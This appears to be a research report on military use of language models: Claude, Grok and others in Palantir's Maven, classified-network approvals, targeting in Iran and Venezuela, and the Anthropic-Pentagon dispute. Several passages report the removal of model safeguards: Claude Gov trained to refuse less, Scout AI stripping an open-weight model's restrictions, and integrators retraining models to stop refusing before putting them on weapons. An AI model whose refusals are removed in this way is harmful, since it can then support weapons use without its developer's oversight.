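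Claude was already in use on classified networks when it received FedRAMP High and approval for impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. An observer who assumed that models are approved for each level in order would have wrongly concluded that summer that Claude needed at least one more approval before it could handle Secret data. Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, began only in the fall of 2025, and they led to the dispute that ended the relationship.

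In March 2026, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News. OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts for classified work by then, but thezvi wrote that their models were not ready.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and Oracle joined later the same day. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to deploy their technology at levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use", which the department says will help to combine data, understand situations and make decisions. The department did not say what each company would provide. Nvidia is best known for chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large clouds. Reflection is a startup that had raised $2 billion in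 October 2025.

An agreement also doesn't mean a model is running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details. More than a month later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

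The approval process seems to have become much faster. Reuters reported that bringing a company onto secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer, and that newer AI companies said it now took less than three months. The shorter figure comes from companies that were trying to sell to the Pentagon, and the department's announcement doesn't include it. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance also took 18 months, but that process vetted the company, so it doesn't show how long a model takes to get approved. Still, a large drop is plausible because the cloud companies had already built approved environments and the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude.

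### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon began moving off Claude because Anthropic refused to let the military use it for every lawful purpose without further limits. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in early March the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran. Three days later Colonel Arlon Smith told Janes that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

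Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September. He said all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The six months had already run out. In a 21 October article on the court fight, Vincent did not say whether the Pentagon had met the new date. Michael's figure is hard to interpret because it could refer to systems, users or queries, and the last tenth may have been the hardest to replace.

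The seven-month timeline for replacing Claude is weak evidence that the military used it heavily, because the Pentagon changes software slowly whatever the software is for. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office takes months there.

Maven's early move also doesn't show that Claude was doing little there, because a system can depend on a model that is easy to replace. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves is simple. The slow parts are getting security approval for the replacement, taking apart each integration, and retraining people who have learned which prompts work and which answers need a second look. Claude sat on top of existing software, so once another model had approval, Palantir could probably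 replace Claude without rebuilding Maven.

The Pentagon's actions during the war are better evidence of how much it relied on Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", after Hegseth had ordered the military to stop working with the company. If the military had used Claude only to draft memos, commanders could have stopped using it that week with little disruption. In September Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He was defending a policy of buying from several companies, but he was also conceding that the reliance was real. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it better than the alternatives. This is weaker evidence, since people who used it only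 for office work would also be reluctant to lose a good tool.

A command can depend on a model for summaries, or even for lists of targets, while people and other software do the rest, so heavy reliance on Claude does not mean that it controlled weapons. In March Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

### How much approval reveals

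Approval for classified networks takes security staff, engineers and separate computing capacity. If the Pentagon wanted a model only for office work, it could do most of that work on unclassified networks for far less money. Approval therefore suggests that the model at least supports operations. Claude is an especially clear case because it ran on classified networks before it was available on the Pentagon's office portal.

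A weakness of this inference is that people who work on a Secret network all day also do routine work there, such as writing memos. The War Department said the May agreements would support "enterprise operations" as well as warfighting and intelligence. The Washington Examiner reported that the agreements would extend OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools from military scenarios to everyday operations. The department also said it wanted to avoid dependence on any one supplier, which gives it a reason to approve models it may hardly use.

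Approval becomes weaker evidence of military use as it gets easier to obtain. Suppose an analyst initially estimates a 50% chance that the military uses a developer's model for operational support or something closer to the use of force. The following numbers are illustrative.

| Approval process | Approved, with such use | Approved, without it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
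| Slow and costly | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Fast and cheap | 90% | 45% | 2 | 67% |

Claude's arrival on classified networks in 2024 was probably stronger evidence of military use than any one of the agreements the Pentagon announced with eight companies on a single day in May 2026.

Approval is even weaker evidence that a model is used for targeting. A model that ranks targets almost always needs approval for classified data, but so does a model that summarizes intelligence reports. If 60% of models not used for targeting would get approval anyway, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.60, or about 1.7, so approval can raise a 20% estimate of targeting use to 29% at most.

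The absence of approval is more informative than its presence. In March 2026, reports emerged that a language model was helping to find targets in Iran. The model was very unlikely to be OpenAI's or xAI's because, although both companies had signed contracts for classified work, neither had a model ready on the networks where the targeting took place.

Usage counts for classified networks would help show whether an approved model is more than a backup. In its May announcement, the War Department said that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, but it gave no figure for the classified networks. Officials would probably keep that figure secret whether it was high or low, so its absence is little evidence of how much the models are used there. Even a high count would not show what people used the model for.

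Knowing which command uses a model would be more useful, especially if the task is also known. Stanley's remark about Iran, for example, tied Anthropic's products to a military campaign, which made office work a much less likely explanation.

Mission-specific testing would be better evidence of targeting use or weapon control than network approval. If the Pentagon only wants help with paperwork, it has little reason to test a model on labeled drone footage or review the model under the directive on autonomous weapons. A test could still end in rejection, so the strongest evidence would be a passed test followed by delivery to a named unit.

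Little of this information is public. In a letter of 2 July about the classified agreements, Senator Warren's office (2026) raised the question of how the Pentagon tells Congress and the public what it uses these tools for. Some of the data should exist, since Claude Gov's monitoring tool recorded a risk score for the prompts military users entered. Anthropic can't see those scores, so only the government or its contractors could release them.

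## Office work, operational support and combat

Most of the military use of language models that outsiders can see is office work, because the Pentagon publishes no usage figures for its classified networks. Evidence of use in combat comes mainly from anonymous sources who told reporters about two operations in early 2026, the raid on Venezuela and the war on Iran.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, available to all service members, civilian staff and contractors. In CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), Hegseth said the department was putting generative AI into its "daily battle rhythm". But the portal handles only unclassified information, even after the addition of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.

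The tasks officials mention are mostly ordinary paperwork. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use ChatGPT to fill out travel forms. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described people discovering that they could use the portal to write a job description, or to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. At a workshop covered in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, instructors showed how to build an assistant that answers questions about dress and appearance rules. A few tasks are closer to operations. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* mentions after-action reports, in which units record what happened in an operation or exercise.

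CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported that the portal had processed 57 million prompts by late May 2026, or about 44 for each of its 1.3 million users at the time, but use varied widely. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day", according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Mazol also said that when the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people were already using generative AI and the department relied on models built in-house.

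Another figure from the same week conflicts with Mazol's total. A top Pentagon official said that the portal had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), but the number of users in one week can't be higher than the number who have ever used the portal. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since the count had already reached almost 1.7 million in early July, before ChatGPT and Grok were added.

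Users also report limits. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil had no application programming interface (API) to let users' own software call the models, did not work inside the official's email inbox, and did not let the official build agents, which are AI assistants that carry out multi-step tasks.

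Taken literally, the complaint about agents was already out of date. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents with a no-code Gemini tool. Those agents ran about 180,000 times a week, fewer than two runs per agent, so many probably saw little use. The official who complained may have meant more capable agents that work across several programs, or may not have had access to the tool. As of early December 2026, no public report indicates that the Pentagon has lifted the limits on API access or email.

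### The raid on Venezuela

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation. According to the article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, the military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, and the mission included bombing several sites in Caracas. The article did not establish what Claude did, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

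*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the raid itself as well as in preparation for it. Axios could not confirm Claude's exact role, but reported that the military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* adds that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid.

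Some later accounts went further than the original reporting. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarized the Wall Street Journal article as describing "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. The Wall Street Journal article mentions both Claude and the bombing but does not connect them.

The Pentagon declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation and that all use of Claude had to follow its usage policies. A senior administration official then complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, which the official took as a hint that the company might disapprove. Michael gave a similar account under his own name on a podcast, according to Fortune (2026), saying Anthropic had asked Palantir. Anthropic denied discussing specific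 operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. This dispute is weak evidence about Claude's role, because Anthropic could have asked even if the military had not used its model.

The reports make it fairly likely that officials used Claude for operational support, perhaps to follow incoming information. They contain almost no evidence that officials used it for targeting.

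### The war on Iran

The reporting on Iran is more specific. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The command declined to comment on specific systems.

The article says Anthropic's tools aided the attack, but it describes the three tasks as the command's general use of Claude and does not tie "target identification" to any particular strike. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, wrote that the command used Claude for all three tasks during the strikes, which goes slightly beyond the original report.

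The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* has more detail from three people familiar with Maven, though not every claim came from all three.

| Claim in the Washington Post | People cited |
|---|---|
| Maven helped with targeting and ranked targets in real time during operations | Three |
| Before the war, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them | Two |
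| Claude with Maven was in daily use across most of the military | Two |
| The combination turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations | One |
| The AI tools also assessed strikes afterward | One |

The claims about speed, which would matter most for judging Claude's effect, come from one person. The claims about targets are better supported, but they describe Maven and Claude together. As Defense One argued, Maven's older software could have done much of that work.

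Officials have confirmed part of this on the record. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said "advanced AI tools" were reducing some processes from hours or days to seconds, Harper reported. He did not name a model, and he said humans would always decide what to shoot. Senior officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon answered questions from The National (2026) about Claude's part in the strikes.

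The evidence that the military used Maven for targeting in Iran is therefore very strong. The evidence that this targeting involved Claude is good but rests on anonymous sources. Two newspapers reported it, but they may have shared some sources.

### A test for hard cases

Many real tasks fall near the boundary between two levels of use. One useful way to sort them is to ask whether the decision to use force would have been different, or come later, without the model. The comparison should be with the same staff using older software and no language model. If the comparison were with a rival model, Claude would seem to make no difference whenever ChatGPT could have done the same job.

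The word "later" needs a limit, because almost any useful software speeds up some decision. Software that fills in travel forms, for example, might get an analyst to headquarters a day sooner. A delay should count only if it would change what a force could do, for instance by giving a mobile missile launcher time to drive away. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI has greatly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it, which is a kind of speed that clearly counts.

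A useful test of whether a model has done targeting work is whether a plausible mistake by the model could have changed what the military attacked. Asking whether the military acted differently because of the model would miss cases where the model ranked targets in exactly the order the staff would have chosen. An outsider who knows how the staff work can often apply the first test without guessing how the war would have gone without the model.

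Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes how American staff select targets. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners produce a war plan, and operations staff write orders for units. A language model could help at any of these stages.

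A model may summarize intelligence that an officer later uses to choose a target. A general briefing on Iran's missile forces is operational support, since the officer still has to consult the target database. But condensing the reports on 50 particular sites is targeting use if the officer chooses from those summaries, because one missing sentence could put the wrong building on the list. In Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed a fence that separated the school from the neighboring military base. No public evidence shows that a language model caused this error, but a summary that left out the fence could have had the same result.

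If an officer has already settled the target, weapon and time, a model that drafts the strike order is providing operational support, because it saves typing without changing the decision. If the model supplies coordinates that nobody has checked, it is being used for targeting. The officer signs the order in both cases, so the signature isn't enough to tell them apart. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions is weak evidence for the same reason.

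The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. A mistake in this legal review could clear a target that a lawyer would have rejected, so the review is also best treated as targeting use.

A model that plans fuel deliveries could have a large effect on the use of force, because without it an attack might start days later or reach fewer targets. Its work is still operational support, since it has not found, located or ranked anything to attack. This case shows that the test can't replace the four levels, because it measures how much a task matters rather than describing the task.

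Logistics work such as fuel planning also complicates the assurance that GenAI.mil is not for combat. An OpenAI official suggested to Tucker that logistics staff at combatant commands could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply updates and draft transportation requirements. Such work could speed up an attack even if nobody involved considered it combat.

Code that recognizes targets could change many of a drone's decisions to use force, while code that displays its battery level is unlikely to change any. But a language model may have written the target-recognition code months earlier and have no part in the flight. Writing such code in advance is weapons development, which the four levels do not cover well because they describe what a model does in operation. If a model writes instructions during a mission and the drone carries them out immediately, the model is helping to control the weapon.

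By this test, Maven appears to have mattered a great deal in Iran, because it sped up decisions and helped set priorities. If the Post's sources are right, a mistake by Claude could also have changed which targets commanders considered first. How much time Claude itself saved is unknown. The test can't be applied to the Venezuela raid until someone reveals what Claude produced and who relied on it.

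### Does office use lead to combat use?

Some people see office use as preparation for combat. On this view, staff learn when to trust a chatbot by using it every day, and the department connects its data to the models in the process. In its launch announcement, CDAO promised a "culture change that will dominate the digital battlefield". One official told Vincent that staff had to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly "to force that learning".

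Several developments in 2026 support this view. The department's GenAI.mil Task Force was helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps streamline their work, according to Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026). The XVIII Airborne Corps also tested Maven in exercises. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes agents that can query live data from the department's central data platform, although the presentation mixes existing features with plans. Mazol said the department would also deploy frontier models on its Secret and Top Secret networks and in special access programs, which have even tighter secrecy rules.

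The opposing view is that the Pentagon is a very large employer buying the same software as everyone else, so its office use of that software doesn't predict use in combat. Michael described the portal as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world". The travel forms, job descriptions and lack of email and API features all fit that account well. It would be strange for a system designed mainly to prepare for war to lack those features.

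The order of events is the best evidence that combat use does not depend on office use. Claude was added to Maven about a year before GenAI.mil opened, and it was never added to that portal. When the war on Iran began, the military's main office model was Gemini, which is made by a different company.

Commanders' habits probably mattered in Iran, but they had formed them in earlier operations. The Washington Post reports that those overseeing the campaign had used earlier versions of Maven during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan and in support of Israel after October 2023. That experience was with a targeting platform, and much of it came before Maven included a language model.

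Office use could still affect how quickly combat use spreads, even though it was not needed to start it. If it does, commands with many heavy GenAI.mil users should adopt language models for operations sooner. The Pentagon has not published the figures by command needed to test this. Until it does, growth in the portal's total users is almost no evidence of targeting use, because a department with three million personnel would probably have bought chatbots even if it had no plans to use them for targeting.

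Mazol's plan could make the total even harder to interpret. If the department extends GenAI.mil itself to classified networks, a single user count could include both people filling out travel forms and people studying targets. The data that agents can reach would then be a better sign of how the system is used than the number of users. An agent with access to live intelligence on possible targets would be much harder to explain as office software than one that needs only a rulebook to answer questions about uniforms.

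## Defense integrators as the route into targeting and weapons

By early 2026, military staff were already using Claude in Maven, but a search for Anthropic's own contracts with the Pentagon would have turned up an agreement to study possible uses. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened one of its lawsuits against the government, describes both arrangements. Under the direct agreement with CDAO, Anthropic was to identify promising uses and eventually design a prototype. Claude had reached classified systems through partnerships with national security contractors that began in 2024.

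These contractors include defense integrators, companies such as Palantir and Anduril that build other firms' models into military systems. The Pentagon buys the finished system from the integrator, so the developer's name may not appear in the contract. Even in late March 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, the military was using Claude mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

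### From the model to the operator

Anthropic trained Claude, Amazon Web Services hosted it, Palantir connected it to its own software, and military commands used the combined system. The three companies announced this arrangement in November 2024. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* reports that Claude had become available on Palantir's platform earlier that month and could already run in Palantir's level 6 environment, which handles Secret data.

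| Link | Who holds the contract | Who can see the queries | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Private terms with the host or integrator | Not the developer, on a classified network | The developer, mostly before delivery |
| Cloud host (Amazon) | The host, with the integrator or the government | Possibly the host's cleared staff | The host can decline to install an update |
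| Integrator (Palantir) | The integrator, with the Pentagon | Probably the staff who run the system | The integrator chooses which models and functions to offer |
| User (a military command) | The Pentagon pays for the accounts | The user, and whoever keeps the logs | The user can ignore an answer |

The developer's row is based on court statements, but the rows for the host and the integrator are partly inferred because their contracts are not public. According to AIChief's summary of the declaration by Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy, a third-party contractor manages the isolated system in which Claude runs. That contractor is therefore more likely than Anthropic to know what users asked.

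A developer decides most refusals in advance, by training the model to decline certain requests. But according to Anthropic's complaint, the company trained Claude Gov to be less likely than the civilian version to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic's usage policy still prohibited some uses, but the company told the court that the policy gave it no special ability to oversee what the government did, so a developer can't check whether the government follows a contractual limit of this kind.

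The integrator has more control but may not be free to use it. Trope explains that ordinary defense contracts require a company to keep working during a dispute, and that stopping would also hurt the performance record officials check before awarding later contracts. If Palantir's Maven contract contains the usual clause, the company could not lawfully switch the system off over an objection to a strike. The clause may be missing from other transaction agreements, the type the developers signed in 2025.

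The Pentagon can also force an integrator to drop a developer's model. When it excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk, Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven even though Palantir was not part of the dispute. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Maven Smart System

Maven is the name of both a Pentagon project and a related Palantir product. Project Maven began in 2017 to train software to find objects in drone and satellite footage. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and now heads CDAO, said analysts who watched screens for 16 hours grew tired and missed things. Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing the work between CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery. Palantir's product, Maven Smart System, shows users what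 this software finds, along with much else.

Public accounts don't even make clear who owns Maven. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes the platform as government-owned, while Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". Both could be partly right if the government owns the data and some of the image-recognition models while Palantir owns the software around them.

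Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps with weather data and troop locations. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley said in March 2026 that decision-makers used to look at eight or nine separate systems, and in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them.

DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in which Stanley showed how a target moves through the system. A user clicks on an object on the map, turns it into a "detection" and sends it into a workflow. Maven then proposes courses of action and helps staff compare the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. After choosing one, they can act on the target from the same screen.

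| Step | What happens | What probably does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Combine | Data from many sources appear on one map | Ordinary data software |
| Detect | Software marks a vehicle or building in an image | Image recognition |
| Nominate | A user adds the object to a list of possible targets | A person, with ordinary software |
| Study and rank | Staff gather reports on each site and set priorities | A language model, with older databases |
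| Match | Staff compare ways of striking the target | Planning software, with a language model drafting options |
| Approve | An officer decides | A person |
| Assess | Staff judge the damage from new images | Image recognition, with a language model summarizing reports |

The Pentagon has not published such a breakdown, so the last column is based on the age of each function and press accounts of what Claude did. Project Maven was created for image recognition, seven years before Claude arrived. Specialized detectors suit that task because they can locate every truck in a video frame within milliseconds. A language model is more useful to an analyst who has 30 written reports about one of those trucks. The division isn't strict, since models such as Claude and Grok can also interpret images.

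A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that some viewers of Stanley's demonstration were wrong to conclude that AI was running the war in Iran. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the same official said Maven could remain a platform for sharing information, which produces possible targets and passes them to people for review, or become a command-and-control platform, from which the military directs its forces. In the second case, a language model inside Maven would be much closer to weapon control, because its output could feed into orders without anyone moving it to another system. Stanley's demonstration suggests that Maven was already moving toward command and control.

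### Maven's growth

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for Maven Smart System with a ceiling of $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, citing expected demand. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

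The war on Iran then roughly doubled the number of users. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes James Mazol as saying that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That pace is good evidence of how much the military relied on Maven, but it doesn't show what any language model contributed.

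On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg also moved the system's administration from NGA to CDAO and told officials to buy it through the Army's existing agreement with Palantir. As of early December, no public announcement appears to confirm they met the deadline.

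Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Maven had not strictly needed the new status. She thinks the status mainly signals to the armed services that they should organize training and maintenance. It is strong evidence that the military intends to keep using Maven for years, but almost none that it will keep using a particular developer's model, since Palantir can replace the model and keep the contract.

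Maven's growth also makes a model's presence there a weaker sign that it is used for targeting. Until October 2026, only selected Marine Corps units could use Maven, and only on the Secret network. A new license then opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network their staff may use. Terrill reports that the Marines have also replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application. In 2024, a model in Maven served a fairly small group of staff at five commands, many of whom worked on operations. Two years later, a model in Maven could be used just to edit a Marine's daily report.

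### What the other partnerships delivered

On 4 December 2024, four weeks after the Claude announcement, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on defense against drones. Anduril makes drones and sensors, as well as Lattice, the software that connects them. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the models could combine information quickly and help operators assess what was approaching. This would be targeting use, even though its purpose is defensive, because the operator has to decide which object to shoot down.

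The companies announced that they would explore the idea but gave no delivery date. Two years later, there appears to be no public record of a fielded counter-drone system that runs an OpenAI model. One may exist in secret, or the companies may have found that conventional software works better. An incoming drone leaves operators only seconds to respond, which favors fast, specialized detectors.

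Thunderforge, a planning project, involves a longer chain of companies. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the lead role to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI software for the military. Anduril was to provide Lattice, and Microsoft was to provide language models. The first users were to be the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which would use Thunderforge to develop campaign plans and allocate resources across a region, mostly a form of operational support. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as well as its own, so OpenAI's technology could reach a war planner through Microsoft and Scale AI without OpenAI having a Thunderforge contract. There is little public evidence of what Thunderforge has delivered, and the original announcement described a prototype.

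Bloomberg reported that OpenAI similarly entered the Pentagon's 2026 contest for voice-controlled drone swarms by working with defense technology companies the Pentagon had selected. The more important change in 2026 was in Maven, where ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude. Vincent quotes Emil Michael as saying that each model has "different attributes depending on the mission", which suggests that users or Palantir can choose between them.

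Of these partnerships, the one between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon has by far the clearest record of delivery. It put Claude on a classified network within weeks and into a wartime targeting system within about 16 months. Palantir already had the network approval, the military users and the data, so the partners only had to connect Claude to them.

### Models in data centers and models on weapons

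All the language models in Maven run on servers. Putting one on a drone or missile is much harder, first of all because of memory. A model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, have to fit in the computer's memory:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Illustrative model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 0.05 billion | 16 | 0.1 GB |
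| Small language model | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB |
| Medium language model | 100 billion | 4 | 50 GB |
| Very large language model | 1,000 billion | 8 | 1,000 GB |

Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 GB of memory and draws up to 700 watts. The largest model in the table would need 13 of these chips, which together draw up to about 9 kilowatts. A small quadcopter needs only 100 or 200 watts to fly, so it could not carry or power them. It could carry a computer that runs the image detector or the small language model.

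Speed is also a problem, because a language model has to read its weights from memory for each token it generates. If a drone's computer reads 100 GB per second, the 4 GB model can generate at most 25 tokens per second. A 20-word answer then takes about a second, during which a drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 20 meters. An image detector can process dozens of video frames in that time. Some large models are faster because they read only part of their weights for each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

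A model in a data center can still direct a weapon by radio, but jamming can break the connection, so a weapon that has to work under jamming needs software on board. Mazol said the Pentagon wants computing power "containerized at the edge", which means servers in containers close to the troops. Such servers could run large models without a link to a distant data center, so a report that a model runs "at the edge" does not mean that it runs on a weapon.

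Scout AI's drone demonstration combined these approaches. According to the company, a model with more than 100 billion parameters interpreted the overall order, and models about a tenth that size ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. The large model was open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and Scout AI had removed its restrictions.

An integrator can download an open-weight model, retrain it to stop refusing requests and install it on a weapon without telling anyone. The developer has no military contract to disclose, can't see the queries and can forbid the use only through a license that it may struggle to enforce. For these models, a lack of ties between the developer and the military is almost no evidence that the models aren't used to control weapons.

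Sometimes the developer gives permission publicly. In November 2024 Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its open-weight Llama models, and Scale AI introduced a version called Defense Llama. An advertisement showed it being used for targeting, suggesting bombs for destroying a concrete building. Targeting specialists told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. The advertisement is good evidence of what Scale AI hoped to sell, but it doesn't establish that any command was using the model this way.

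Engineers can also pass skills from a large model to a small one by training the small model on the large model's answers. A weapon might then carry some of a frontier model's abilities even though the frontier model never left its data center.

### What an outsider can watch

**Partnership announcements** are weak evidence of military use. They are easy to make, bring publicity and usually come before the work. In late 2024, the announcement about Claude looked much like the one about OpenAI's work with Anduril, but only the Claude announcement led to known use in a war. An announcement is more informative if it describes something users can already do, as the one about Claude did.

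**Integrators' contracts and subcontracts** are better evidence because they involve money and specific work. A contract's line items list what the government is paying for, and an item for language-model tools in a targeting application would be hard to explain as office software. Federal rules also require many prime contractors to report their direct subcontracts, but they exempt classified information and general supplier agreements that serve several contracts. A language-model license could easily fall under the second exemption.

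The sums may also be too small to notice. Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Top Secret network, according to a court declaration by Stanley reported in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026). At an illustrative commercial price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year. Secure hosting would add to this, but the model could account for little more than 1% of what the Pentagon may spend on Maven in an average year.

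**Fielded software and training material** are the best evidence, because they can connect a named model to a task and a group of users. A course that teaches targeting staff to rank sites with Grok would leave little doubt that the military uses it for targeting. Outsiders can often learn that such material exists without being able to read it. The Marine Corps, for example, has announced that Maven training is available, but keeps it on a restricted government website. Release notes, course outlines, job advertisements and photographs of classes may reveal more.

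Stanley's declaration is the closest public equivalent for a frontier model. He stated that Grok "is deployed" in Maven to support missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Unlike the newspaper reports about Claude, this statement comes from a named official, the head of the Pentagon's AI office. It is strong evidence that Grok was supporting targeting by June 2026, though the mention of recruitment shows how varied the tasks had become.

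Stanley's claim about the start of the war is much less convincing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), he credited Grok, through Maven, with enabling American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That period ended in early March, when Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the Pentagon was still testing Grok as a replacement in June. Grok may have been on those systems earlier than outsiders knew, or Stanley may have credited it with what Maven as a whole did.

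He had a reason to make Grok sound essential, since the government wanted the court to dismiss a lawsuit against xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued over air pollution from the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers in and near Mississippi. Without that lawsuit, the public might still not know that the Pentagon was using Grok for targeting.

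## Disputes over permitted uses: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Court papers from another pair of lawsuits reveal much more about what the Pentagon wants from AI developers. Anthropic sued in March 2026, after the Pentagon declared the company a risk to military systems. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, ruling out autonomous weapons among other uses. The record is good evidence that the military needed Claude, but much weaker evidence that it wanted Claude for autonomous weapons or the other uses Anthropic had ruled out.

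### The clause and the two exclusions

An any-lawful-use clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the developer. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to include one in every Pentagon contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The clause matters most where the law is permissive. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and intelligence agencies can analyze personal data that companies sell, such as phone locations, even when the data are about Americans.

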